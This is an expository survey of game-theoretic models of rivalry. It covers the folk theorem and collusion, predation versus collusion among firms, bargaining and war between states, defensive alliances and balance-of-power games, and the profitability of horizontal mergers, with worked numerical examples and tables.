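The weaker state in Fearon's model can only threaten a war to the finish, and a small slice of territory isn't worth one. Agents that expect to deal with each other for years can make a milder threat. Each can keep the peace as long as the others do, and retaliate against anyone who breaks it.

The main result about threats of retaliation is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. If players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain almost any division of the gains from cooperation, provided each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a standard version in 1986.

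Suppose two firms sell the same product, customers buy from the cheaper one, and a monopolist would earn 100 a year. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns 50. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns nearly 100 this year, but the rival then sells at cost forever, and neither earns anything again. Charging the monopoly price together is worth 50 / (1 − δ) to each firm, which is at least 100 if δ is 0.5 or more. With ten firms, each gets a tenth of the profit, and δ must be at least 0.9.

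Agents who choose between guns and butter can do the same. At γ = 1, two agents with 50 units each earn 25 a year if they arm and 50 if they don't. An agent that arms slightly while the other is unarmed can seize all 100 units once, but then faces an armed rival and earns 25 a year. Peace is better for both if δ is above two-thirds. If they instead have 70 and 30 units, the richer agent needs a δ of only 0.4, but the poorer one needs 0.93 because it has less to lose. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace this approach to Robert Axelrod's work in the 1980s and suggest that it could explain norms of low spending on arms.

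In both examples, the victim can still retaliate the following year. The folk theorem can fail if the first attack may also remove the victim permanently.

### Why everyone waits for a strong moment

Wiseman uses the standard repeated game between firms but lets them go bankrupt and leave forever. Each firm has a level of financial strength that all the others can see. This level changes at random, partly depending on the firm's profits, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war.

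He assumes that firms that cooperate fully don't go bankrupt, and that any firm can push its rivals towards bankruptcy by holding down their profits. He also assumes that a firm that survives long enough will pass through every level of strength, so today's weakest firm will sometimes be the strongest.

The second assumption does not fit every industry. When American railroads went bankrupt in the 1880s, courts relieved them of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. Bankrupting a competitor therefore did not remove it, so the ordinary threat of retaliation could still support a cartel.

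Let a be a firm's chance of winning a price war at the best possible moment, when it is at its strongest and all its rivals are at their weakest. Let M be the profit of a monopolist, and J the largest total profit that n firms could earn by cooperating. Patient firms cannot cooperate for long if

a × M > J / n

In words, a price war started at the best moment must be worth more than an equal share of the cooperative profit.

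To see why, suppose that two firms can earn 100 a year between them, a monopolist would also earn 100, and a is 0.8. A price war has a limited expected length, so its losses hardly matter to a very patient firm. Starting one at the best moment is therefore worth nearly 80 a year. If neither firm ever goes bankrupt, each will eventually have such a moment, and a patient firm loses little by waiting for it. So each must expect nearly 80 a year from any equilibrium in which both survive. Together they would have to earn almost 160 a year, but they can earn only 100.

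One firm must therefore fail before both have had their turn at the top. If several firms remain after the first bankruptcy, the same argument applies again until at most one is left. The firm that starts out stronger is more likely to survive, but it isn't certain to.

A weak firm would promise a strong one 80% of all future profits to avoid a price war. The strong firm can't rely on this promise, because the weak one would stop paying once it became strong. This is the same commitment problem as in a preventive war. In Powell's example, one side knew it was declining, but here even a firm that is just as likely to recover has reason to attack at its peak. Wiseman notes that the price war would be unnecessary if firms could commit to future prices.

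The result covers every Nash equilibrium, so no other scheme of rewards and punishments would help. It also holds if one firm has a permanent advantage, such as lower costs, because that firm would still want to attack when its lead was largest.

However, "immediate" here refers to discounted time. At δ = 0.999, the first hundred periods carry less than 10% of the total weight, so a price war could count as immediate even after a long stretch of cooperation. Wiseman rules this out for firms that compete on price, provided also that higher profits make a firm stronger and that the risk of bankruptcy in any one period is small. Patient firms then earn almost nothing in any period when two or more are still in business.

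Southern Bell behaved much like these firms around 1900. A competitor in Lynchburg, Virginia, proposed that both companies raise their rates and not take each other's subscribers, but Southern Bell refused. We can't tell from one refusal what the company expected to gain, but the offer was close to a bargain that the folk theorem would support.

### How much must a monopoly be worth?

If firms sell identical products at the same constant cost, a monopolist earns as much as any group of cooperating firms combined. A price war is then inevitable if the chance of winning it at the best moment is above 50% with two firms, or above 20% with five.

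Coexistence is easier if the firms can earn more together than a monopolist could alone. In the earlier example with rising costs, their joint profit was a third higher than monopoly profit. Suppose instead that it is 50% higher. An equal share is then worth 75% of monopoly profit, so a firm needs more than a 75% chance of winning at its best moment to gain from fighting.

Cooperation fails if one firm is likely enough to win a price war, and that depends on how far apart the firms' strengths can drift. Suppose there are three levels of strength above bankruptcy. A firm at the top level fails after three falls, while a rival at the bottom level fails after one. If each is equally likely to be the next to fall, the strong firm loses the price war only if it falls three times in a row, a one in eight chance. Its chance of winning is about 88%, which is high enough for cooperation to fail.

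The attacker may also weaken faster than its rival. In this example, it must flood the market until the price reaches zero, losing money on everything it produces, while the rival can stop production and lose nothing. The table shows how many levels are enough to rule out cooperation when joint profit is 1.5 times monopoly profit. The chances of winning are calculated for falls so rare that the two firms never fall at once.

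| Speed at which the attacker weakens | Levels of strength | Attacker's best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its rival | 3 | 88% |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 80% |
| Ten times as fast | 15 | 76% |

Even a large disadvantage for the attacker doesn't protect coexistence if strengths can drift far enough apart.

If joint profit is twice monopoly profit, coexistence lasts whatever each firm's odds of winning a fight. In Wiseman's example, two firms sit at opposite ends of a street, and each sells to the customers who live nearer to it. At the price that maximises profit, a firm that ruined its rival would gain no customers, because those at the far end would find its product too inconvenient to buy. Each firm already earns as much as a monopolist would, so it would gain nothing from a fight even if it were certain to win.

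### Ordinary levels of patience

Wiseman's theorem applies to firms that care almost as much about the distant future as about today. At ordinary levels of patience, a higher δ still raises the value of both continued cooperation and eventual monopoly, and either effect can be stronger.

*Supplement to "When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?"* (Wiseman, 2017) gives two examples in which each firm is either strong or weak, and a firm can fail only when it is weak and earns nothing. Cooperation lasts if an equal share is worth more than a strong firm could expect from undercutting weak rivals and starting a price war. The table gives both values as percentages of monopoly profit.

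| Market | Firms | δ | Value of attacking | Equal share | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.80 | 30.7 | 33.3 | Yes |
| First | 4 | 0.80 | 25.6 | 25.0 | No |
| First | 4 | 0.82 | 24.7 | 25.0 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 0.90 | 50.6 | 50.0 | No |
| Second | 3 | 0.90 | 33.28 | 33.33 | Yes |
| Second | 4 | 0.90 | 25.2 | 25.0 | No |
| Second | 3 | 0.95 | 39.5 | 33.3 | No |

More patience allows four firms to keep cooperating in the first market but causes cooperation among three firms to break down in the second. The number of firms has no consistent effect either, since an extra rival reduces both a firm's share of the profit and its chance of winning a price war. Most of these margins are tiny, so the examples show that such outcomes are possible, not that they are likely.

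An unequal split can sometimes keep the peace when an equal one would fail. In another example, δ is 0.95 and a strong firm can expect 51% of monopoly profit from a price war with a weak rival, so it would reject an even split. The firms can cooperate if the stronger one gets 90% of the profit whenever their strengths differ. Peace is then worth about 64% of monopoly profit to the strong firm and 36% to the weak one, while their best attacks would yield 58% and 27%.

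The weak firm accepts a tenth of the profit because it may be the strong one later. The split also makes this reversal less likely, since a firm with 90% of the profit has a 5% chance of weakening each period, compared with 17% for a firm with half. The strong firm therefore has less reason to use its advantage while it lasts.

Cooperation can also break down and resume. In the last example, two firms share the monopoly profit when they are equally strong and fight a price war when they aren't. A price war lasts about nine periods on average and ends in bankruptcy 56% of the time. Otherwise, the stronger firm weakens and the two start cooperating again. If both firms start out weak, it takes 106 periods on average for one to fail, compared with fewer than nine if they fought continuously. An observer who saw only part of this could easily mistake it for lasting coexistence.

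### When new rivals can enter

In many industries, several firms do coexist for decades. Apart from limited patience, Wiseman attributes this to the possibility that new firms may enter. Entry can give the existing firms in his model a reason to leave each other alone, whereas in the usual theory it makes a cartel harder to sustain because high prices attract newcomers.

Three firms can deter a newcomer that one firm could not. Suppose that a permanent monopoly is worth 100, entering the market costs 30, and all firms are equally strong. A newcomer facing one incumbent has an even chance of outlasting it, worth 50, so it enters. Against two incumbents, its chance is one in three, worth about 33, so it still enters. Against three, its chance is one in four, worth 25, so it stays out.

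In the equilibrium that Wiseman constructs, the incumbents charge the monopoly price and jointly start a price war against any newcomer that pushes the number of firms above a certain limit. If one incumbent attacks the others, they fight back until the attacker fails. Even if the attacker won, new firms would enter until the cartel was back to its usual size, so a patient firm has little reason to fight for such a brief monopoly. But this equilibrium requires a large enough cartel and patient enough firms, and the model also has other equilibria with lower prices.

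*A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2024) studies an incumbent that faces one potential entrant after another. When a firm enters, the incumbent can tolerate it or attack it with low prices, and the entrant then decides whether to stay. The result may be lasting coexistence, a series of entrants that the incumbent drives out, or a monopoly that no firm challenges.

Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a period alone, 6 when it shares the market and 2 when it attacks, with δ at 0.9. An attack costs it 4, and every later period without a rival gains it 4. If the chance of a new entrant is 30% each period, the expected gain before the next entry is worth about 6.8 today, so the attack is profitable. If the chance is 60%, the gain is worth only 2.25, and the attack is profitable only if it also deters later entrants.

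Entrants can earn 3 in their first period, before the incumbent has time to react. If entering costs 2, they can make a quick profit and leave as soon as the incumbent attacks. If it costs 5, an entrant that expects an attack stays away. The table shows the outcome that is best for the incumbent.

| Chance of a new entrant each period | Entering costs 2 | Entering costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Repeated entry and predation | Lasting monopoly |
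| 60% | Coexistence | Lasting monopoly |

Coexistence is also an equilibrium in the other three cases if an attack costs the entrant 4 a period. An entrant that expected peace from next period on would accept that loss to earn future profits worth 27. The attack would then fail, so the incumbent would have no reason to attack. Under the same costs and profits, whether a weak firm survives can therefore depend on what both firms expect.

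These results partly answer the legal scholar Robert Bork, who doubted that firms ever engage in predation because he thought new entrants would arrive before the predator could recover its losses. Rey and colleagues find that he is right when entry costs nothing and a new entrant is always ready. Otherwise, predation can be profitable, though it may still fail in practice. They cite a study of British shipping around 1900 that lists 14 cases in which entry led to predatory pricing, and the entrant left in only six of them.

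Entry helps several firms coexist in Wiseman's model because a lone incumbent could go bankrupt in a price war. The incumbent in the second model can't, so it risks losing only some profit when it attacks. Among states, the closest equivalent to entry may be a conquered province breaking away. A conqueror that expected frequent revolts would have less to gain from absorbing its neighbours, particularly if a revolt could bring it down.

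### From price wars to wars between states

Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, apply similar reasoning to a network of countries that bargain with full information. Each country's military strength changes at random, in a way that depends partly on how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly through the network.

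Slow shifts in power, such as those from economic growth, therefore matter more here than in the preventive-war model. Wiseman argues that the possibility of large future changes can cause a war now, even if those changes would come gradually. The argument depends heavily on patience. If a reversal of strength takes twenty years, what happens after it carries 12% of the total weight at δ = 0.9, but 82% at δ = 0.99. A government that expects to lose office within a few years may act as if δ were closer to 0.9.

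Wars also do damage that a price war does not. If a war between two states permanently destroys a share d of what they could have had together, Wiseman's condition becomes a × (1 − d) > 1/2. A state with an 80% chance of winning at its best moment would then fight only if the war destroyed less than 37.5%. If war destroys half or more, even certain victory is no better than an equal peace.

Krainin and Wiseman find that peace between countries with limited patience is easier to sustain if their military strength is equal, or if something preserves the existing inequalities. The reason is probably the same as for the firms. Equal states have no advantage to lose by waiting, and a state that expects to keep its lead doesn't need to use it now. A treaty that fixes the ratio between two navies might therefore keep the peace by protecting the stronger side's lead. As in Wiseman's examples, the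 number of countries has no consistent effect.

These findings bear on the dispute over whether equality is dangerous. Organski expected conflict when a challenger caught up with the dominant state. In this model, the danger comes from a lead that may not last. A challenger that is still catching up already threatens the dominant state's lead, so both accounts could fit the same war.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, give a different reason why a longer future can favour war, one that does not require random drift in strength. Victory may bring a permanent advantage and, as in Powell's example of costly deterrence, end the need to arm against the rival.

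In their 2007 survey, Garfinkel and Skaperdas set this out in a two-period model. Suppose two equal sides dispute 200 units in each period, γ is 1, and a war in the first period would destroy a tenth of the resource in each period. If they settle, each side gets 100 in the first period and 55 in the second, after spending 45 of its 100 on arms. If they fight in the first period, each has an even chance of taking 180 in each period, and the winner has nobody left to arm against. Spending on arms in the first period is the same either way, because both sides have already armed.

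Leaving that cost out, war is worth 90 + 90δ to each side, and settlement is worth 100 + 55δ. Settlement is better if the two sides care only about the present, but war is better if δ is above about 0.29. The share that war must destroy to prevent it is

δγ / (2 + 2δ + δγ)

At γ = 1, this is 14% when δ is 0.5 and 19% when δ is 0.9. Greater decisiveness also makes war more attractive, because it leads both sides to spend more on arms if they settle.

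Both sides would do better if they could settle now and agree not to arm in the next period. At δ = 0.9, that would be worth 190 to each, compared with 171 from war and 149.5 from an armed settlement. But the game has no later period in which to punish a side that broke the agreement. A longer game might not help, because a side that armed slightly against an unarmed rival could eliminate it at once, leaving no one to retaliate.

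Patience can help keep the peace if wars are temporary. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) models an aggressive country that demands concessions from another without knowing how hard they are for it to make. The threat of war makes the other country concede. In the long run, the two can keep returning to peace after a war only if they are patient, war is damaging and concessions are easy to make.

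In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari also let the loser survive, though a war changes how much power each side has. They find that the main cause of war is a mismatch between military and political power. Wiseman's two firms face a similar problem when their strengths differ, since an equal split would give the stronger firm less than it could expect from a price war.

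## Can weaker agents hold a dominant one in check together?

In the conquest game, a ruler attacks rivals one at a time, and each rival fights alone. If the rivals can pool their forces, the largest single holding may no longer be enough to conquer them. But the allies have to trust each other to help during the war and not to turn on one another afterward.

### The more-than-half rule

Dziubiński and colleagues add defensive alliances to their game. After the random draw picks a ruler, the others can form alliances, whose members pool their resources to defend any member the ruler attacks. Decisiveness (γ) is so high that the larger side almost always wins. If anyone can ally with anyone, a ruler can become the hegemon only if it holds more than half of all resources, because otherwise the others are stronger together.

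An alliance therefore doesn't protect the weaker rulers when the holdings are 4, 2 and 1, because the strongest has 57% of the total. At γ = 2, its chance of conquering both falls from 81% to 64% if they fight together, but it still expects to gain. With holdings of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest ruler has only 44% of the total. Its chance of beating the other two together is 39%, so it would expect to end up with about 3.5 units if it attacked, and it does better by staying at peace and keeping its 4.

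Geography can weaken this protection if allies must be able to reach each other without crossing the attacker's land. In a line of seven kingdoms, for example, the middle one might have 4 units of resources and the other six 1 each. The middle ruler holds only 40% of the total, but each side can assemble at most 3 units against it, so it can conquer one side and then the other. Dziubiński and colleagues show that on longer lines of this kind, a central ruler can do the same with little more than a third of the total.

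If a new road joined the two ends of the line, all six weak kingdoms could ally and outweigh the strong one in the middle by 6 to 4. They would also be safe if the strong kingdom were at one end of the original line. Peace is certain in this model if every neighbour of every ruler can join an alliance with more resources than that ruler has.

### Would the allies turn on each other?

These alliances never break up, and their members can't attack each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin drop both assumptions in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. Part of the winning group can then eliminate the rest of it.

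Suppose three agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger partner would then eliminate the weaker one. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses, so all three survive even though none has promised to protect the others.

Three agents with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can together eliminate a fourth with a strength of 10, because their combined strength is 12. They can do so safely, since the three of them then return to balance. None of them would gain by siding with the strongest agent instead, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and would eliminate its partners next.

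The table shows who survives in several cases, assuming that survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their strength.

| Strengths | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone |

An agent with a power of 6 could have coexisted safely with any two of the others, but they each get a larger share without it. Being the strongest is therefore dangerous for an agent with less than half of the total power.

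The victim's power disappears in this model, but a conqueror usually keeps what it takes. If the three allies share the 10 units in proportion to their strength, their balance survives. But if the agent with 5 gets more than 6 of those units, it will hold more than half the total and can eliminate the other two. A coalition against a dominant state therefore has to agree on how to divide the spoils, or its victory may create another dominant state.

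Niou and Ordeshook allow resources to move between states and find that anarchy can still protect every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), written with Gregory Rose, a state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. If every state is essential, the system is stable in the sense that no state disappears.

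When four states hold 4, 2, 2 and 1 units of resources, a coalition needs more than 4.5 units to win. The smallest state is essential because its 1 unit can give a majority to either the largest state or the two middle states together. When the holdings are 5, 4, 3 and 1, the smallest state still has 1 unit but can't change the result of any contest, so the others have no reason to preserve it.

A threatened state may also be able to save itself by making a concession. Suppose the states with 5 and 4 units plan to divide up the state with 3. The threatened state can give one unit to the largest state, which then has 6 of the 12 units, exactly half. The state with 4 no longer wants to help the largest state grow, because any further gain would let that state conquer everyone. So concessions to the strongest state can end in coexistence if they leave it with exactly half the units, unlike the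 endless concessions in Fearon's two-state model.

### Which divisions of wealth are stable?

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, studied agents who can form any coalition and rob any weaker one without cost or risk. In his main example, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. He looked for a stable set, which is a collection of ways to divide the wealth. No robbery that the winners want and are strong enough to carry out can turn one division in the set into another, but some such robbery can turn each division outside the set into one inside it.

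According to MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, Jordan proved that this example has only one stable set. With three agents and 12 units, it contains three kinds of division:

| Holdings | Why the division lasts |
|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | The others have nothing to fight with |
| 6, 6, 0 | Neither of the two can overpower the other |
| 6, 3, 3 | The two poorer agents together match the richest |

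In the 6-3-3 case, the richest agent could rob one of the others if the third stood aside. But it would then have 9 units and could rob the third agent as well. The third agent therefore has reason to help the victim, and their combined 6 units are just enough to stop the robbery. With more agents, a division in which one agent holds everything is still stable. In every other stable division, each agent's share of the total is either zero or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

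The balance of 5, 4 and 3 isn't stable under these rules, because the agents with 5 and 4 can take everything from the one with 3 and divide it so that each has 6. The agent that had 4 then doesn't need to fear being next, because it is as strong as its partner. It couldn't protect itself this way in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where nobody could take over a victim's power.

A slight change can end coexistence in Jordan's game. If the holdings move from 6, 3 and 3 to 6, 3.1 and 2.9, the agent with 3.1 can rob the poorest one while the richest stands aside. If the richest agent instead has 6.1, it can take everything. Jordan's later article, *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division of resources.

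This fragility comes partly from assuming that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing. At γ = 2, an agent with 6.1 units that attacked allies with 5.9 would have only a 52% chance of winning and would expect to end up with about 6.2 units. A war that destroyed 2% of the total would cancel that gain. Real balances probably don't need to be nearly as exact as Jordan's.

Power can also come from numbers. In another of Jordan's examples, the larger coalition always wins, and wealth matters only when the coalitions are the same size. Two agents who own nothing can therefore rob a third who owns everything, so sole ownership isn't stable.

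MacKenzie and colleagues show that agents may be able to sustain different balances from the same starting strengths. In their game, one agent has a strength of 10 regardless of its wealth. Three weaker agents can match it only at four divisions of wealth, all of which leave the strong agent with nothing. The game has two stable sets, each containing two of these four divisions and the one in which the strong agent owns everything. Whether a balance is stable can therefore depend on which other divisions the agents regard as stable. However, the game has this result because its designers made the weak agents unusually strong at those four divisions, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

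### Why alliances may keep changing

Alliances in these models form whenever agents need them, but in practice states have to arrange some of them beforehand and spend resources on military planning and diplomacy. Jackson and Nei (2014) ask which networks of alliances would last under these conditions in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*.

In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is greater than the defenders' strength, after an adjustment for any advantage that geography or technology gives to either side. A network is stable if it meets three conditions:

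- No group of allies can defeat another country.
- No two countries could make this possible by forming a new alliance.
- No country could drop an alliance and remain safe.

Jackson and Nei prove that no network with any alliances meets these conditions, however strength is distributed. Suppose country A is allied with B. Alliances are costly, so A would keep this one only if it needed B's help against some group of attackers led by C. But C then has a reason to win over B, because an alliance with C would let B join the attack. The attackers would be at least as strong as before, and A would lose the defender that kept it safe.

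The only possible exception is a world without alliances, which is stable if the weakest country could hold off the two strongest together. If all countries are equally strong, defending must at least double a country's strength.

The argument depends on countries dropping alliances that they don't currently need. If alliances required no resources, countries could keep some in reserve. It also matters how far ahead countries look. If three countries have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 and defenders have no advantage, an alliance between the two weaker countries is enough to stop the strongest. In Jackson and Nei's model, the country with strength 4 would then join the strongest against the weakest for a share of the spoils. The agents studied by Acemoglu and colleagues would refuse, because they expect the stronger partner to attack them next. Jackson and Nei mention forward-looking countries as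 a possible extension.

Their result also changes if attackers must all be allied with each other, which makes attacks harder to organize. If countries are equally strong and attackers have an advantage, a large enough number of countries can form a stable network of alliances. The advantage makes isolated countries vulnerable, so countries have a reason to keep several alliances. But if defenders have an advantage, no network with alliances is stable.

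### What trade changes

Jackson and Nei then let allies trade. A country may now keep an alliance it doesn't need for defence, because ending the alliance would reduce its income. These extra allies also make the country harder to attack. A country that joins an attack on a trading partner loses that trade, so it has less reason to change sides.

Suppose all countries are equally strong and each earns the most with ten trading partners. If no two countries have more than two partners in common, the network is stable as long as defending multiplies strength by at least 11/7, or about 1.6. This holds no matter how valuable the spoils of war are, because too few of a country's own allies can join any one attack on it.

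If the spoils are small enough, countries don't attack their trading partners even when they could win. At least two attackers share the spoils, so each gets at most half. If losing a partner costs a country 3 in income, it gains nothing by attacking that partner for spoils of 6 or less. When the spoils are that small, any network in which every country has ten partners is stable if defending multiplies strength by at least 11/9, or about 1.2.

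These results are for equal countries, so they are little help in judging whether trade would restrain a dominant one. Jackson and Nei expect similar results for unequal countries but don't work them out. A country far stronger than all its partners might be able to attack without allies. It might also lose little from ending trade with a small partner, or expect to keep the partner's production after conquering it.

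Their data show a large change around 1950:

| | Before 1950 | After 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% | 95% |
| Wars per 10,000 pairs of countries per year | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Part of the fall in the last row reflects the growing number of countries, many of them far apart. The rate per country fell by about two-thirds between the periods before and after 1960.

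Trade as a share of world output doesn't follow the same pattern. Exports reached 11.9% of output in 1913, just before the First World War, but only 7.1% in 1950, when the more peaceful period began. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* reports that Jackson and Nei therefore looked at the number of trading partners, which rose from about 3 per country in 1870 to between 17 and 34, depending on the definition. This fits their model better, but they turned to it after total trade failed to match the record.

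Jackson and Nei find that from 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner lowered a country's odds of being at war by about 8%. The estimate is only weakly significant and loses significance once they allow for fixed differences between countries. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons, rising incomes and the spread of democracy make it hard to isolate the effect of trade.

They argue that nuclear weapons alone can't explain the change, because without trade their model has no stable network of alliances under any military technology. But this doesn't rule out nuclear deterrence as a cause of peace, since countries may keep alliances for reasons the model omits, such as shared ideology or uncertainty about future threats.

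### Free-riding among allies

Like the members of Hausken's groups, allies have an incentive to leave the fighting to each other. Free-riding helped keep the peace in his model because every group suffered from it, but a dominant agent acting alone doesn't have this problem.

Suppose a dominant agent and an alliance compete for a prize of 100 units at γ = 1. If the alliance acted as one, each side would spend 25 units on fighting and have an even chance of winning. If the alliance had three members who chose their own contributions and would share the prize equally, each would count only a third of the alliance's gain. Together they would spend 6.25 units, while the dominant agent would spend 18.75 and win 75% of the time. Against ten such members, it would win 91% of the time.

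Free-riding is less tempting when every ally knows that its own help is decisive. In the earlier case, agents with 3, 4 and 5 units can stop one with 10 only if all three take part, so none of them can leave the fighting to the others. If another agent with 3 units joins, the allies have 15 units in total, and any one of them except the agent with 5 could stay out without changing the result. Each of the other three may then stay out in the hope that the rest will fight.

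Spare strength still makes the alliance safer if allies are unreliable for other reasons. Suppose each ally has a 20% chance of failing to appear. The alliance of 3, 4 and 5 then fails 49% of the time. With the extra member, it fails only about 10% of the time if the agent with 5 always appears. A larger alliance is worth having unless the extra members make everyone much less willing to fight.

A strong ally can also give others resources to defend themselves. MacKenzie and colleagues give the example of Google selling patents to the phone maker HTC. Days later, HTC used them to sue Apple, which had been taking legal action against makers of phones that ran Google's Android system. Great powers similarly give military aid to weaker states. The recipient of such aid doesn't have to trust a promise of future help, although the aid still uses up the giver's resources.

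Allies' trade with the aggressor can make free-riding worse. Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, argues that allies often stand aside to protect this trade. He also tested whether a state is less likely to attack if it depends on trade with its target's allies. Such dependence was associated with fewer militarised disputes between 1951 and 2010, but he found no significant effect on the outbreak of war.

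The estimated effect on war points towards peace and is larger than the one for lesser disputes, but it is too imprecise to establish or rule out an effect, probably because wars are rare. One of Choi's examples is also weak. He says that Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 didn't damage its trade with Britain's allies, since its net trade rose from $712 million in 1981 to $2,764 million in 1982. But net trade is exports minus imports, so it can rise when imports fall.

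Written promises may not solve the problem either. Choi cites an estimate that about 73% of defence pacts in force since 1950 require members to defend each other no matter who attacks. Yet allies can still claim that a treaty doesn't cover a particular case. Jackson and Nei have similar doubts about collective security, in which all countries agree to punish any aggressor. It works only if each country believes the others will carry out the punishment, and several small wars since 1945 brought no such response.

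### What if the alliance forms too late?

Allies may agree that they should resist a dominant agent but wait too long. Suppose three rulers hold 4, 3 and 2 units. The two weaker rulers can stop the strongest if they combine at once, but if the strongest conquers the ruler with 2 first, it has 6 of the 9 units and no alliance can stop it. The more-than-half rule avoids this problem by letting rulers form alliances after they know who may attack but before any fighting starts.

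When there are more weaker agents, they have a little more time to respond. Suppose a ruler with 4 units borders six others with 1 each, and all six can combine. After one conquest, each side has 5 units. After two, the ruler leads 6 to 4. But the other five might not treat the loss of one small kingdom as an emergency, especially if they believe the conqueror will stop there.

A late response can still succeed if conquered resources take time to become military strength. In the same example, the ruler would have a force of only 4 after its first conquest, so the remaining five could defeat it and restore the lost kingdom. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 met this kind of late response. Kuwait had no major military alliance, but Choi notes that a coalition of 35 members took up arms against Iraq, and the occupation ended after seven months. Iraq had little time to turn Kuwait's oil into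 a stronger army, and it was under a near-total United Nations trade embargo.

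## When do agents merge by consent or under threat?

Allies who pool their forces stay independent, so any of them can refuse to help when the others need it. A merger removes that risk by putting their resources under one owner. It can also leave everyone better off if the parts produce more together than separately. But many mergers that would bring a joint gain never happen, and others happen only because the buyer has made refusing worse than accepting.

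### Dividing a joint gain

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve if their members can make binding agreements. A game is superadditive if any two separate groups can get at least as much together as apart. Fighting strength is superadditive in a rich-rewarding contest.

Suppose three towns produce 20 each on their own, any two produce 70 if they unite, and all three together produce 90. This game is superadditive, but the union of all three won't last. An equal split gives each town 30, and two of them could leave and get 35 each. Any other split has the same problem, because the two towns with the smallest shares get at most 60 between them, less than the 70 they could produce as a pair.

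In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. Here the core is empty. The three towns can form a stable union only if together they produce at least 105, which is 1.5 times what a pair produces. If they produce 120, the core includes an equal split of 40 each, but also a split of 50, 50 and 20, in which the third town gains nothing from joining.

This calculation assumes that a group's output doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Merging firms usually still have competitors, whose reaction can turn a gain into a loss.

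### Why two firms may lose by merging

*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) studies mergers in Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price falls as total output rises. In the simplest version, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Each of n equal firms then produces 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)².

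Three firms produce 1/4 each and earn 1/16 each, so two of them earn 1/8 together. If those two merge, the market has two firms, which earn 1/9 each. The merger therefore reduces the partners' joint profit from 1/8 to 1/9.

The partners lose because the third firm expands when they cut output. Before the merger, they produced 1/2 between them. If the third firm stayed at 1/4, the merged firm would cut its output to 3/8 to raise the price, and would earn 0.141. But the third firm expands to 1/3, and its profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111, although it paid nothing for the merger. The merged firm could avoid the loss by committing to keep producing 1/2, but its rival has no reason to believe it would.

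If all three firms merge, no outsider is left to expand output, and total profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Salant and colleagues show that a merger in this model always loses money if it includes less than 80% of the firms in the industry. With five firms, a merger of four breaks even. In larger industries, a merger must include a larger share of the firms to be profitable, such as nine out of ten or 92 out of 100. The table shows the partners' joint profit in an industry of twelve firms, as a percentage of what a monopolist would earn.

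| Firms that merge | Joint profit before | Joint profit after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| 12 | 28.4 | 100.0 |

A firm that bought its rivals one at a time would take a long series of losses before making a profit. But in Fearon's model of territorial concessions, the larger state gains from each one.

Salant and colleagues cite evidence that many mergers in the early twentieth century were unprofitable. The model could explain these losses, but executives who understood it would not have proposed those mergers. They might also have run the merged firm differently from a Cournot firm, for example by keeping output high to discourage rivals from expanding.

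### Savings from size

The merged firm in this example is no more efficient than its rivals, but small savings would change the result. Suppose the highest price any customer would pay is 2 and each firm's cost per unit is 1, which gives the same profits as before. Two of the three firms then gain by merging if the merger lowers their cost per unit by just over 3%. A 9% reduction raises their joint profit from 0.125 to about 0.155.

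The two firms can also gain by merging and closing one plant if each plant's fixed cost is more than about 22% of what each firm earned before paying it.

Martin Perry and Robert Porter studied another kind of saving in *Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (1985). In their model, each firm's costs rise as it produces more from a given amount of capital. A merged firm owns the capital of both partners, so it can produce more before its costs rise, which can make a merger of only two firms profitable. Salant and colleagues add that rising costs make it harder for firms outside the merger to expand.

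### Everyone wants to sell last

Even when merging the whole industry would be profitable, each owner may prefer to let the others merge first, which is known as the holdout problem. If two of the three firms merge, the third earns 1/9, twice as much as each partner's half of the merged firm's profit. Its owner therefore won't sell for less than 1/9 if the other two are going to merge anyway.

In *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, Kamien and Zang (1990) found that, under simplifying assumptions, a firm can monopolise an industry by buying its competitors only if the industry has relatively few firms.

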